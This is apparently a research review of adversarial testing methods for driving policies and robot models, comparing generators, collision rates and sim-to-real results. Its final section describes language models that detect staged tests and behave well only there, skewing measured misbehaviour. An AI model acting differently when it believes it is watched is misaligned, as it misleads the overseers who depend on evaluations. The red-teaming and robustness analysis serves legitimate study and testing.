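At $\alpha=0.5$, every parameter lies halfway between its values in the two networks. The mixed network proposes a set of paths, and the program picks the best one under the tester's chosen weights. The tester can trace a whole frontier this way without further training, whereas RIGID needs 54 training runs for one curve.

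Averaging the parameters of two neural networks usually ruins both. Nie and colleagues rely on *linear mode connectivity*, the observation that networks fine-tuned from the same starting point on related tasks often remain good all along the straight line between them. They also prove a guarantee. Let $R_\mu$ be the reward of a tester who gives danger a weight of $\mu$ and realism $1-\mu$, and let $\hat\theta_\mu$ be the best possible network for that tester. Then

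$$R_\mu(\hat\theta_\mu)-\max_{\alpha}R_\mu(\theta(\alpha))\;\le\;C\,\|\theta_{\text{adv}}-\theta_{\text{real}}\|^2$$

The mixture is thus close to the best network if the two fine-tuned networks are close to each other. The constant $C$ depends on $\mu$, the training weights and the curvature of the two rewards.

The proof assumes that both rewards are smooth and strongly concave near the two networks, so each is shaped like a single rounded hill there. If both rewards are quadratic with the same curvature, the mixture is exactly optimal for every $\mu$ between 0.1 and 0.9. At $\mu=1$, it loses 1% of what the tester would lose by using the network that is best for realism alone.

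The general guarantee is much weaker. For the same two parabolas at $\mu=0.5$, the mixture is perfect, but the bound is as large as the loss from using either fine-tuned network unmixed, so it can't show that mixing helps. The concavity assumption also rules out dents in the frontier, which are where weighted sums fail.

The experiments give better evidence. A separately trained network with weights of 0.3 for danger and 0.7 for realism caused collisions in 50.68% of scenes, with a behaviour penalty of 0.444. The evenly mixed network did only slightly worse, at 50.41% and 0.483. Nie and colleagues also found combinations with more danger and lower penalties by adding extra multiples of the changes that fine-tuning had made to the original network, so the line between the two networks being mixed isn't the true frontier.

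### Four drivers, four frontiers

Nie and colleagues tested four driving policies. The first replayed the recorded human path and never reacted. The second used the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a standard formula for following the car ahead, with added rules for changing lanes. The third was trained with reinforcement learning on unaltered scenes. The fourth was a rule-based expert that used the exact positions of all nearby cars to predict collisions, and slowed down to avoid them.

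The table shows how often SAGE caused a collision at three settings. The behaviour penalties were nearly the same for all four drivers, at about 0.33, 0.49 and 1.44. The last column is the area under each curve divided by its width. This figure is rough because each curve has only three points.

| Tested driver | Most natural | Middle | Most dangerous | Average along the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
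| Replayed recording | 16.26% | 50.41% | 76.15% | 59% |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 13.90% | 20.98% | 33.51% | 26% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.20% | 13.66% | 28.42% | 20% |
| Rule-based expert | 4.89% | 11.14% | 19.84% | 14% |

The replayed driver's curve measures how dangerous the scene becomes if nobody responds. It climbs steeply at the natural end, where the collision rate triples as the behaviour penalty rises from 0.332 to 0.483. This is unsurprising, since a car that never brakes is easy to hit with a fairly ordinary manoeuvre.

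For the reinforcement-learned driver, almost the same increase in penalty adds only 2.5 percentage points to the collision rate, or about nine scenes out of 370, a difference that could be due to chance. The rate doubles only when the penalty reaches 1.468. Most of the damage to this driver therefore requires distinctly less natural behaviour from the opponent, which is the trade-off a developer wants.

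However, the reinforcement-learned driver may look more robust than it is. The opponent aims at the path that the driver took in the first run, so if the driver then brakes or drifts, the attack may miss even if the driver handled the threat badly. An opponent that reacted during the run, like RIGID's simulated person, might cause more collisions at the same level of naturalness, so the true curve could lie higher. The replayed driver doesn't have this problem because it takes the same path every time.

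Some of the collisions may also be unrelated to the attack. In a separate experiment, a driver trained in the same way, without altered traffic, crashed in 23% of ordinary test scenes. To separate the two causes, a tester would have to subtract each driver's crashes in the unaltered scenes.

### Which generator is most natural?

The next table compares SAGE with three other generators, all tested against the replayed driver. The rule-based generator mixes points from the tested car's path into the opponent's and draws a smooth curve through them. SEAL uses a learned score to pick dangerous paths. The last column gives the Wasserstein distance between the opponents' speeds and those in recorded traffic, which is the average amount by which the speeds would have to shift to match. In the last three columns, lower values are more natural.

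| Generator | Collisions | Behaviour penalty | Kinematic penalty | Distance from recorded speeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 100% | 2.798 | 5.614 | 8.546 |
| CAT | 94.85% | 8.941 | 3.143 | 7.233 |
| SEAL | 63.93% | 3.017 | 2.423 | 6.959 |
| SAGE, most dangerous | 76.15% | 1.429 | 2.479 | 8.088 |
| SAGE, middle | 50.41% | 0.483 | 2.064 | 8.471 |
| SAGE, most natural | 16.26% | 0.332 | 1.998 | 9.313 |

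The rule-based generator dominates CAT on the behaviour penalty, because it causes more collisions with less odd turning. The frontier for that measure consists of the rule-based generator and the three SAGE settings. On the kinematic penalty, CAT is more natural than the rule-based generator and is on the frontier. SEAL is too, because it narrowly beats SAGE's most dangerous setting.

When naturalness is judged by speed, CAT dominates every SAGE setting. The order of SAGE's own settings also reverses, and the supposedly most natural one is the furthest from recorded traffic. The penalty has no term for unusual speed, so a car that crawls smoothly along a fast road gets a low penalty even though few drivers would do this. This is a likelier explanation than Nie and colleagues' suggestion that SAGE finds coherent but statistically rare manoeuvres, because rare attacks can't easily explain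 why the distance is greatest when SAGE is set to attack least.

The two penalty columns also favour SAGE because, unlike CAT and SEAL, it was trained to minimise exactly these penalties on the same 370 scenes used in the comparison. The speed column is therefore a fairer test of general naturalness, although it compares whole collections of paths and could miss a single absurd one.

The table leaves out KING because its result is hard to trust. Nie and colleagues reimplemented it, and its distance from recorded speeds was 255.5, more than 25 times that of any other generator. This suggests a fault in their reimplementation more than a weakness of the original method.

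Which method is more damaging also depends on the measure. CAT causes more collisions than SAGE's most dangerous setting, but SAGE has the higher average danger score, at 4.121 against 3.961. Since earlier collisions score higher, SAGE's collisions must happen just before the middle of the scene on average, and CAT's somewhat after it.

The generators also rank differently against different drivers. CAT's collision rate falls from 94.85% against the replayed driver to 18.21% against the rule-based expert, slightly below SAGE's 19.84%. Against the reinforcement-learned driver, the rule-based generator still causes collisions in 65.57% of scenes, more than twice as many as any other generator. But its kinematic penalty rises above 110, so most of those attacks probably involve motions that no car could make.

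### Training drivers on generated conflicts

Developers can also train driving policies on generated conflicts. Nie and colleagues trained reinforcement-learning policies on 300 scenes with each generator and tested them on another 70. With SAGE, they increased the difficulty gradually. Attacks appeared in 10% of the runs at first and in 90% by the halfway point, while the weight on danger rose from 0.5 to 1.

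The table shows the share of test runs in which each driver crashed.

| Trained with | SAGE's scenes | CAT's scenes | Rule-based scenes | Ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 31% | 30.7% | 33.4% | 16% |
| CAT | 37% | 29.8% | 38.9% | 18% |
| Rule-based generator | 33% | 34.8% | 29.3% | 13% |
| Unaltered traffic | 44% | 45.4% | 46.1% | 23% |

Each of the three adversarially trained drivers has the lowest crash rate against its own generator. A developer who tested only on one generator's scenes would therefore conclude that training with that generator works best. The retrained robot in the itch task had the same advantage. Results on the other generators' scenes are more informative, and the SAGE driver comes second on both. On CAT's scenes, it trails the CAT driver by 0.9 percentage points, far less than the reported spread of 4 to 5 points.

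The last column shows that the driver trained against the rule-based generator, which makes the most physically extreme attacks, crashed least in ordinary traffic. But it had apparently learned to avoid crashes by driving timidly, which makes sense when opponents can appear from anywhere. It completed only 63% of its routes on average, compared with 77% for the SAGE driver and 72% for the one trained without attacks, and its average speed was about a third lower than the SAGE driver's. Its low crash rate is therefore not good evidence that plausibility doesn't matter in training.

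The SAGE driver's better balance may come as much from the gradual schedule as from the plausible attacks. CAT and the rule-based generator have no adjustable weight on danger, so their attacks couldn't grow harsher in the same way. Training a driver with SAGE at a fixed setting would help separate the two explanations. The test scenes also weren't entirely new, because Nie and colleagues had tuned SAGE on all 370 scenes, including the 70 used for testing.

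All these generators take ordinary driving as their reference, but people don't drive normally in the seconds before a crash. Stoler, Yang and colleagues (2025) therefore built *RCG* around a reference that includes real accidents. They selected roughly 144 crashes from about 1,000 surveillance videos and reconstructed the paths of 385 road users. They used these paths to refine a network that groups similar driving behaviour, then replaced the danger scores in CAT and SEAL with a score for how closely behaviour resembles real unsafe driving. Driving policies trained on the resulting scenes had success rates 9.2% higher on average across seven test settings. With this reference, a late swerve can count as natural even though it almost never occurs in everyday traffic. However, the reference set is small, and software estimated its paths from video.

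### Generators from 2026

In the 2025 paper, Nie and colleagues dismissed diffusion models as too slow for generating traffic during training. Phoolari, Kara and colleagues (2026) largely remove that objection in *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation*. Their model starts from a prediction network's proposals instead of pure noise, so it needs only five denoising steps. Planning the next move for up to 64 road users takes 91 milliseconds, or 129 when the program also steers the result towards a chosen goal. The opponent replans every tenth of a second of simulated time, so it can respond when the tested car brakes.

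The tester controls the attack with a pursuit weight and a step size, and can change either without retraining. Phoolari and colleagues tried three combinations on 100 scenes.

| Pursuit weight | Collisions | Opponents leaving the road | Distance from recorded motion | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.9% | 2.8% | 0.53 | 4.21 m/s |
| 30 | 33.6% | 3.9% | 0.58 | 6.05 m/s |
| 60 | 47.8% | 5.8% | 0.66 | 7.82 m/s |

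The trade-off remains even when the opponent can react. The distance from recorded motion may understate the trade-off because it averages acceleration and jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) over all road users in a scene, so dozens of normal cars can mask one strange opponent. Like SAGE's penalty, the distance has no term for speed.

*SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) searches for a driving policy's particular weakness. It examines which parts of the camera image the policy relies on, how uncertain its decisions are and how abruptly its steering changes. A vision-language model diagnoses the problem, and a language model then writes new scenes that target it. For example, if the policy reacts late to oncoming cars, SPHINX generates more scenes with oncoming cars. The scenes must run in the simulator, obey physics and follow the traffic rules, but SPHINX doesn't score them for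 naturalness, so it doesn't produce a trade-off frontier.

Do and colleagues retrained four driving systems on scenes from SPHINX, which raised their average success rates from 22–37% to 86–93%. Systems retrained on scenes from the best competing generator reached 58–70%. But the test combined scenes from all the compared generators, including SPHINX, and Do and colleagues don't break down the results by generator. In the SAGE cross-tests, driving systems did best on scenes from the generator they were trained with, so part of SPHINX's lead may come from the SPHINX scenes in the test.

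These two generators make attacks faster and better targeted. Neither shows that a tester can get more collisions without giving up some naturalness.

### Could the driver have avoided the collision?

A collision shows a weakness in the tested driver only if a better driver could have avoided it. Suppose a car travels at 15 metres per second, can brake at 7 metres per second squared, and has no room to swerve. It needs 15² / (2 × 7) ≈ 16 metres to stop, or about 24 metres if the driver takes half a second to react. If an opponent pulls out and blocks the lane 12 metres ahead, no driver can stop in time. At 20 metres, only a driver who reacts almost instantly can. At 40 metres, a collision is clearly the driver's failure.

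People do pull out of driveways without looking, so the opponent's path in the 12-metre case can be natural even if the collision is unavoidable. Avoidability determines whether the test is valid, because a scene with no safe response isn't a solvable task.

SAGE's feasibility rule checks the opponent's path against the road and the other traffic, but it doesn't check whether the tested car can avoid a collision. Nie and colleagues also designed the danger score to reward early collisions, partly because they are harder to avoid. This pushes the search towards scenes where the tested car can do least, which may make the problem worse. Their results don't show how many of the collisions were avoidable.

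In *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025) use a language model to invent the main threat, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a truck. Their program then moves background cars to narrow the tested car's escape routes and block its view. Three driving policies trained by reinforcement learning crashed in 82.0% of these scenes on average, compared with 75.1% of scenes from the best earlier generator. Such tests are legitimate because real traffic sometimes hems a car in, but as the escape routes close, a higher collision rate becomes weaker evidence of a flaw in the policy.

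Some researchers exclude unavoidable collisions. Stoler and colleagues removed them from the accident videos by hand. Do and colleagues rely on their traffic rules to exclude them, and give the example of a car forced to drive the wrong way into oncoming traffic. But their tests include wrong-way drivers, and the retrained systems handled 81% to 93% of those scenes, so breaking a traffic rule evidently doesn't make a collision unavoidable. A car ahead can also obey every rule and still brake when the tested driver has no time to respond.

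A more direct check is to rerun each collision with other drivers in the tested car. If any of them gets through safely, the collision was avoidable. Nie and colleagues already had four drivers they could have used, but their program made new attacks for each one, so the collision rates don't show how the expert would have done in the scenes where the learned driver crashed. Even if all the substitutes crash, the collision may still have been avoidable. The rule-based expert, for instance, responds to danger only by slowing down, so it would fail in a scene that requires a swerve.

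A planner that knows the opponent's path in advance gives a firmer limit on which collisions a driver could have avoided. If a thorough search over all possible steering and braking finds no escape, nobody could have avoided the collision. If it finds one, that escape might still require braking before a real driver could see the opponent, so the tester also has to decide how much warning a reasonable driver would have had.

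Unavoidable collisions can still be useful if the tester measures how hard the cars hit. In the 12-metre case, a driver who brakes at once hits the opponent at about 7.5 metres per second, and one who reacts half a second late hits it at about 12.7. A yes-or-no collision score is the same for both drivers, although the second crash involves almost three times as much energy.

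## Which plausible changes break manipulation and navigation policies?

Testers of driving policies can use recordings of ordinary traffic as a reference for what is plausible. Nobody has a comparable record of how kitchens, workbenches and tools vary, so testers of robot arms usually list what could change, such as the position of a bowl or the angle of a lamp, and search over those changes.

Most of the policies in these tests are *vision-language-action models* (VLA models). A VLA model receives camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the bowl next to the plate", and outputs movements for a robot. Developers start with a model that has learned from internet data how pictures relate to text, then train it on recorded robot demonstrations. One VLA model can therefore carry out many tasks, but it often fails when something irrelevant to the task changes.

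The usual test is LIBERO, a collection of simulated household tasks. The vision-language-action (VLA) models $\pi_0$-FAST, OpenVLA-OFT and $\pi_{0.5}$ complete 96% to 98% of trials on ten of its pick-and-place tasks. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) changed the scenes of these ten tasks but not the instructions, and found hundreds of versions in which the models failed.

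### How Q-DEG finds difficult scenes

Their method, Q-DEG, describes a scene with 25 numbers. Six set the position and angle of the camera, three the position of the lamp, three the colour of the table and three the colour of reflections. The remaining ten set the positions of the objects. The search repeats five steps:

1. An optimiser draws eight scenes at random from a bell-shaped distribution, which is centred on the original scene at first.
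2. If a scene contradicts the instruction, a program repairs it with the smallest possible change. For example, if the bowl "next to the plate" has ended up far from the plate, the program moves the two back together.
3. The policy attempts the task four times in each scene. The scene's score is the share of failures, but a scene in which all four attempts fail scores zero.
4. The program records how the policy's network responds to the start of each attempt, compresses the response to two numbers, and uses them to place the scene in a cell of a 100-by-100 grid.
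5. The optimiser earns a reward for each scene and shifts its distribution towards scenes with high rewards. Repaired scenes lose some of their reward.

The reward in the last step makes the search look for varied failures. Each cell has a threshold $t$ that starts at zero. A scene with score $F$ earns $F-t$, and the threshold then moves a tenth of the way towards any higher score:

$$t\leftarrow 0.9\,t+0.1\max(F,t)$$

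Suppose ten scenes in a row land in the same cell, each with a score of 0.75. The threshold rises to about 0.49, so an eleventh such scene earns only 0.26. A scene that makes the policy fail half the time but lands in an empty cell earns 0.5. This difference steers the optimiser away from a weakness it has already explored.

Giving a scene a score of zero when the policy fails all four attempts also provides Q-DEG with a check on validity that the traffic generators lacked. If the policy succeeds once, the task is possible in that scene. However, the rule hides some of the policy's worst weaknesses. A scene in which the policy fails 90% of the time has a 66% chance of producing four failures, so the search will usually discard it. A scene that defeats this policy every time always scores zero, even if another policy could handle it.

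Zhao and colleagues accept this loss because they want to retrain the policy on its own successes. They also drew scenes evenly from the whole permitted range. Among 800 such scenes, they found none that $\pi_0$-FAST sometimes solved and sometimes failed, and an average of 29 for OpenVLA-OFT and 179 for $\pi_{0.5}$. The policies failed consistently in many of the others.

### Before and after fine-tuning

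For each difficult scene, the researchers kept the shortest successful attempt. They fine-tuned the policy to imitate these attempts, along with some of its original training data, and held back a fifth of the scenes for testing. They did the same with scenes from two simpler searches. One made small random changes to the original scene, and the other used the same optimiser as Q-DEG but rewarded only failure, not variety.

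The table shows success rates before and after fine-tuning on Q-DEG's scenes.

| Test scenes | $\pi_0$-FAST | OpenVLA-OFT | $\pi_{0.5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 96.8% → 89.6% | 96.2% → 93.8% | 98.4% → 95.6% |
| From random changes | 29.2% → 48.7% | 56.3% → 78.1% | 77.4% → 88.1% |
| From the failure-only search | 27.9% → 29.8% | 45.8% → 75.8% | 55.0% → 58.0% |
| From Q-DEG | 54.8% → 56.1% | 47.2% → 69.1% | 38.0% → 81.8% |

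All three policies improved on every set of altered scenes and got slightly worse at the original tasks. The largest gain was 43.8 percentage points, by $\pi_{0.5}$ on scenes from the search that supplied the training data. That policy gained only 3 points on scenes from the failure-only search.

The benefit of variety also depends on the policy. Averaged over the four rows, $\pi_{0.5}$ did nearly as well after training on scenes from the failure-only search (79.1%) as on scenes from Q-DEG (80.9%). OpenVLA-OFT reached 79.2% with Q-DEG's scenes and 70.1% with those from the better of the two simpler methods. Training on scenes from either simpler method made $\pi_0$-FAST worse on average.

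Q-DEG doesn't measure naturalness. The repair step ensures that the instruction still fits the scene, but the search doesn't penalize odd camera angles or unlikely table colours. To find out which of these failures users will meet, a tester has to judge separately how natural the scenes are.

Zhao and colleagues also trained $\pi_{0.5}$ in a simulated copy of two tasks and then tested it on a real arm. In one task the arm had to reach for a bowl in the middle of a table, and in the other for the bowl next to a plate. A trial succeeded if the gripper got around the rim of the right bowl within three minutes. They gave the comparison policy the same amount of extra training on the original demonstrations. This control was missing when He and colleagues retrained their itch-scratching robot.

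The policy trained on Q-DEG's scenes reportedly did best. The other policies often moved the gripper to the same wrong place, such as an empty patch of table beside the bowl, which suggests that they had memorised positions. But each policy had only 20 trials per task. A policy with a true success rate of 50% would succeed between 6 and 14 times in about 95% of such runs, so small differences between policies could be due to chance. The experiment also tested whether varied training helps a policy move from simulation to a real arm, but it didn't recreate Q-DEG's difficult scenes to see whether the real arm would fail in them.

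### Rewording the instruction

A related method, Q-DIG, keeps the scene fixed and varies the instruction. According to Zhao and colleagues, it generates instructions that describe the task accurately but still make a VLA model fail. Requiring accuracy helps keep the test cases valid, as repair does in Q-DEG. If the table holds two bowls and the instruction only mentions "the bowl", picking up the wrong one is hardly evidence of a flaw in the policy, because the instruction doesn't specify which bowl to pick up.

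An instruction can describe a task accurately and still be unnatural. For example, nobody would tell a robot to "elevate the hemispherical vessel adjacent to the dinner plate." Testers have better tools, such as perplexity, for judging whether an instruction is natural than for judging whether a scene is.

There is little evidence on the effect of wording alone. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) summarises LIBERO-PRO, a harder version of LIBERO on which models that had scored above 90% fell to almost zero. But LIBERO-PRO also moves objects and changes the surroundings, and the summary doesn't separate the effects of those changes from the effect of rewording instructions.

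Kim also tested seven VLA models on 68 industrial scenes in a different simulator. All seven models, including one that had scored 97.65% on LIBERO tasks, failed every scene, while a hand-written controller completed all 68. Kim attributes the failures to the change of simulator, but the scenes were different too. A fault in how the models were connected to the simulator could also explain why every model failed even the ordinary scenes.

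### Deformed and misplaced objects

*Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changes the shape of the object that the robot manipulates. Some points on the object's surface are marked as handles, which the search may move, and others as anchors, which stay in place. A program then bends the rest of the surface smoothly to fit these points. On a USB plug, for example, anchors can preserve the part that enters the socket. Either a person or GPT-4o chooses the handles, and GPT-4o is prompted to balance the plausibility of the new shape against its chance of causing a failure.

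The search tests a set of shapes in simulation, keeps those on which the policy does worst, and varies them again. It needs no access to the policy's internals. Goel and colleagues also ran the search with a limit on how far the handles could move on average. The table shows how much of its original success rate each policy lost. A loss of 50% means a policy with a success rate of 90% fell to 45%.

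| Task | Loss without a limit | Loss with a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping household objects | 76.3% | 58.3% |
| Opening a drawer | 98.9% | 44.7% |
| Inserting a plug, using exact positions | 74.0% | 60.9% |
| Inserting a plug, using a 3D scan | 71.7% | 43.4% |

Each row gives two points on the trade-off between deformation size and damage. More than half of the drawer policy's loss comes from large deformations, while the first plug policy loses most of its success even when the changes are small. Plotting the full frontier would require more points and a better horizontal axis than deformation size, because the limit measures distance from the original shape and the search never compares its shapes with the dents, wear and design differences of real products.

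A tester can also add a new object without changing the existing ones. *RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) first records where the gripper travels and grasps during normal runs, then puts a hazardous or fragile object there. If the robot does nothing unsafe, the program moves the object closer to the gripper's path and tries again, up to ten times. Six VLA models behaved unsafely in 64.9% to 95.5% of runs on average, for instance by hitting the object or picking it up.

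OpenVLA, an older model that is also worse at ordinary tasks, had the lowest rate. Some of the unsafe acts require the robot to complete one step before it can do harm in the next, so a less capable robot has fewer opportunities. Extra objects are common, but these rates don't describe a typical cluttered table because the program chose the extra object's position by following the robot's movements.

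### Changes in the middle of a task

All these tests alter the scene before the robot starts, but in a real kitchen someone may move the bowl while the arm is reaching for it. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests such changes with 8,000 pairs of runs for each of 14 policies.

The first run of each pair has no interruption. The second repeats the same movements until the gripper comes near the target, and then one thing changes. Because the two runs are identical up to that moment, any difference in the overall success rate comes from the change. There are eight types of change, with 1,000 pairs each.

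Every policy's success rate fell after the change, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. The rate for the most successful policy, MolmoAct2, fell from 80.3% to 66.9%. It failed 20.8% of the cases that it had completed without an interruption (1,336 of 6,427). SmolVLA had the smallest drop, 11.0 points, but only because it had completed 26.1% of the cases before the change. It failed 56.1% of those after the change.

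The five policies that also learn to predict how the scene will develop did not consistently do better than the ordinary VLA models when the scene changed.

The table groups the changes into four families and shows the smallest and largest loss among the 14 policies.

| Family | Changes | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry | The target or its destination moves | 21.2 to 52.4 |
| Observation | The camera shifts or its picture becomes noisy | 13.3 to 49.7 |
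| Appearance and clutter | Lighting, colours or irrelevant objects change | 1.2 to 16.2 |
| Path | An obstacle appears near the target | 1.8 to 8.3 |

Moving the target was the most damaging single change for 11 of the 14 policies, but the effect of a change can depend heavily on the policy. Zhang and colleagues compared three policies on the 1,000 camera cases and also tested them with the camera already shifted at the start.

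| Policy | Original view | Shifted from the start | Shifted during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 68.2% | 1.3% | 12.4% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 79.5% | 51.3% | 55.3% |
| HiMem-WAM | 72.5% | 68.8% | 72.6% |

HiMem-WAM's results show that most of these tasks can still be solved after the camera moves, so X-VLA's collapse is a real weakness. All three policies did better when the camera moved later, partly because they had already made progress with a familiar view.

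Slow reactions explain only part of the problem. These policies plan several movements at a time and carry them out before observing the scene again. In tests that varied this interval for four policies, a change in the scene lowered success in all 18 settings, by 11.1 to 23.0 points. Observing more often sometimes reduced success. After a change, X-VLA succeeded in 39.2% of cases when it observed the scene every 16 movements, but only 10.8% when it did so every two.

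A program checked that each altered scene was stable, that objects rested on something and stayed visible, and that nothing collided unexpectedly. Zhang and colleagues say these checks don't establish whether people would find the changes natural or whether every task can still be completed. They haven't finished their check with human reviewers.

This caveat matters most for the geometry changes, which caused the largest losses. The bowl moves abruptly with no visible cause, whereas in a kitchen the robot would see a hand take hold of it and might respond differently. Camera knocks and sensor faults can be sudden in ordinary use too, so the observation results are probably the better guide to it. Solvability is easier to settle, because reviewers need to check only the cases that none of the 14 policies completed after the change.

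### A frontier for a small rover

*Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta, 2026) plots a frontier that looks much like the one for natural adversarial examples. It tests a small wheeled rover whose neural network steers it around a taped track using a front camera. In each test case, a program adds up to ten round patches of random noise to the camera image.

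The search looks for sets of patches that change the steering as much as possible while altering as few pixels as possible. It scores each set on 51 pictures that represent different situations on the track, because patches designed for one picture may have no effect in another. It also works out which parts of the picture most affect the steering and puts more patches there. It keeps up to 20 sets that no other set beats on steering change or pixel count without doing worse on the other.

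Sohail and colleagues then ran each set in a simulator and recorded whether the rover left the track, and how soon. They plot time to failure against the number of changed pixels and summarise the frontier by its hypervolume, the size of the region it dominates. A higher hypervolume means faster failures from fewer changed pixels, so a tester comparing rovers would prefer the one with the lower value.

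| Search | Median share of patch sets that caused failure | Median hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 53.9% | 0.65 |
| One picture at a time | 50.0% | 0.69 |
| 51 pictures | 57.5% | 0.68 |
| 51 pictures, guided by influence on steering | 70.0% | 0.73 |

The guided search clearly caused failures more often, but its lead in hypervolume was statistically significant only against the unguided search. Failure rate and hypervolume can give different results because hypervolume is calculated only from patches that drive the rover off the track. A search that produces one excellent set and 19 useless ones can get a high value.

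The frontier measures how many pixels a change alters, not how natural the change is. When a cloud covers the sun, nearly every pixel changes, so the search, which can only alter less than 10% of the picture, could never produce this ordinary event. A few discs of random noise that stay in the same part of the picture change few pixels, yet hardly anything in normal use would cause them. Dirt on the lens comes closest, but it blurs or blocks the view and doesn't look like random noise. The pixel count also treats a barely visible change and a switch from black to white as equal.

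To turn this plot into a natural-adversarial frontier, a tester would have to replace the pixel count with a score based on what the rover's camera records, including shadows, glare and dirt. The shape of the curve could then change completely.

### Can people find the failures by hand?

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, held a contest to test whether experienced people could replace automated searches for ways to break a robot. They asked 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to topple a simulated four-legged robot as it walked across flat ground. The volunteers used joysticks to push its body with up to 100 newtons in each direction, roughly the weight of a 10-kilogram load, and to interfere with its sideways and turning commands.

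After learning the controls, each volunteer had five minutes to make the robot fall, and only three succeeded. The quickest of the three took 4.0 seconds on average. An adversarial policy trained by reinforcement learning took 1.38 seconds, even with two restrictions. To make the contest fairer, the researchers let it change its pushes only five times a second and hid the robot's joint positions from it.

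Random testing did no better than most of the volunteers. In a related experiment that used only pushes, four standard tests, including constant pushes and sudden impacts, never toppled the robot in 1,000 trials, while a trained adversary toppled it every time.

The contest is good evidence that a robot can survive hours of manual testing and still have a serious weakness. The target was a simple example policy that had not been trained against random pushes, so a well-protected robot should be even harder to break by hand. But the comparison of times favors the adversary, because it leaves out the adversary's training, and the volunteers might have improved with more practice. The contest also doesn't show how natural the successful attacks were. In the RIGID study, the expert mostly had to use exaggerated movements to make the itch-scratching robot fail.

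### Do simulated failures happen on real robots?

Nearly all these searches run in simulation, where robots can fall and collide thousands of times without damaging hardware. Their results matter only if real robots fail in the same way. Goel and colleagues checked this by 3D-printing two of the deformed plugs and running 40 trials per shape on a real arm. They also tried policies they had retrained in simulation, one on each shape.

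| Plug | Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 96% | 90% |
| First deformed plug | Original | 25% | 22.5% |
| First deformed plug | Retrained on it | 87.8% | 90% |
| Second deformed plug | Original | 45% | 55% |
| Second deformed plug | Retrained on it | 93.8% | 82.5% |

With 40 trials, chance can move a success rate by 10 points or more, so the two columns agree about as well as could be expected. A second arm had similar trouble with printed household objects. Its success rate fell from 80% to 30% on a deformed mustard bottle and from 90% to 35% on a deformed screwdriver. These prints show that the shapes are physically possible and cause failures, but not that customers will own objects shaped like them.

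The policy retrained on the first shape got worse on the original plug, falling from 96% to 87.5% in simulation and from 90% to 85% on the real arm. Goel and colleagues write that retraining left performance on the original plug intact, but that holds only for the policy retrained on the second shape.

In the rover study, Sohail and colleagues tested whether the real rover matched the simulation for both harmful and harmless patches. They chose 60 sets of patches, half of which had driven the simulated rover off the track and half of which had done no harm in simulation. They ran each set once on the real rover and compared the result with two simulated runs, for 120 comparisons in total.

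| | Real rover left the track | Real rover stayed on |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated rover left the track | 58 | 3 |
| Simulated rover stayed on | 28 | 31 |

The real rover failed in 95% of the comparisons where the simulated rover failed, but that figure partly reflects its high overall failure rate of 72%. It also failed in 47% of the comparisons where the simulated rover stayed on the track. The simulator predicted only 67% of the real failures, so a pass in simulation is weak evidence of safety.

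Some of the missed failures may be due to the track layout rather than the simulator. The real track was U-shaped with tight turns, while the simulated one was a large oval with long straights, so the real rover had less room to recover. Running the simulated and real tests on the same layout would show how much of their disagreement comes from the track.

Patches that caused early failures in simulation also tended to cause early failures in reality, with a correlation of 0.617. The sample size is unclear. The paper reports that 27 sets of patches caused failures in both settings. Two runs of each would give at most 54 matching failures, but the table lists 58. The reported p-value of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ fits a sample of 58. A sample of 27 would give a p-value of about 0.0006, so chance would still be an unlikely explanation.

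The simulated and real limits match most closely for walking robots. Shi and colleagues attacked a much stronger policy than the one in the contest, one that had helped a team win a competition for robots in tunnels and caves. Their adversary falsified the robot's tilt readings and gave it misleading steering commands. In both simulation and reality, the robot kept its balance with tilt errors of up to 2° but lost it with errors of up to 3°. After the researchers retrained it with attacks in 5% of its practice runs, new adversaries couldn't topple it even with errors of up to 5°.

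They chose these limits from experience with real robots. On a flat indoor floor, the error in the robot's tilt estimate reached almost 3° when they checked it against motion capture. They also penalised the adversary for abrupt changes, because real errors rarely jump back and forth between extremes. The false readings are therefore realistic in size and smoothness, but their timing may not be, since the adversary chose each error to suit the robot's posture at that moment. Neither false tilt readings nor misleading commands could topple the robot alone, so a fall of this kind without an adversary would require both to go wrong together in a matching pattern.

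## What changes when the tested system can detect the test?

Shi and colleagues kept their false tilt readings small and smooth so that they resembled real sensor errors. If the readings had been absurd and the robot had been able to detect this, it might have stopped or switched to another sensor. The test would then have measured that reaction instead of the robot's ordinary walking. Naturalness therefore also matters because a system that detects an artificial input may react to its artificiality, and that reaction doesn't predict how the system behaves in ordinary use.

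Language models make this problem more serious because they can often detect from a scenario's details that it is staged. Suppose a tester runs a model through 100 scenarios. The model detects that 20 of them are tests and behaves well in those, and it misbehaves in 8 of the other 80. The measured rate of misbehaviour is 8%, but the model might have misbehaved in any number of the 20 if it had not detected the test, so its true rate in such situations could be anywhere from 8% to 28%.

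### Naturalness as detectability

Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, define naturalness by how well an observer could detect the interference. They study an adversary that sits between an agent and its environment and replaces what the agent observes. Let $\rho$ be the distribution of everything the agent sees and does in an ordinary run, and $\rho_\nu$ the same distribution under an attack $\nu$. An *ε-illusory attack* lowers the agent's total reward as far as possible within a limit on the KL divergence between the two:

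$$\min_{\nu}\;\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho\,\|\,\rho_\nu)\le\epsilon$$

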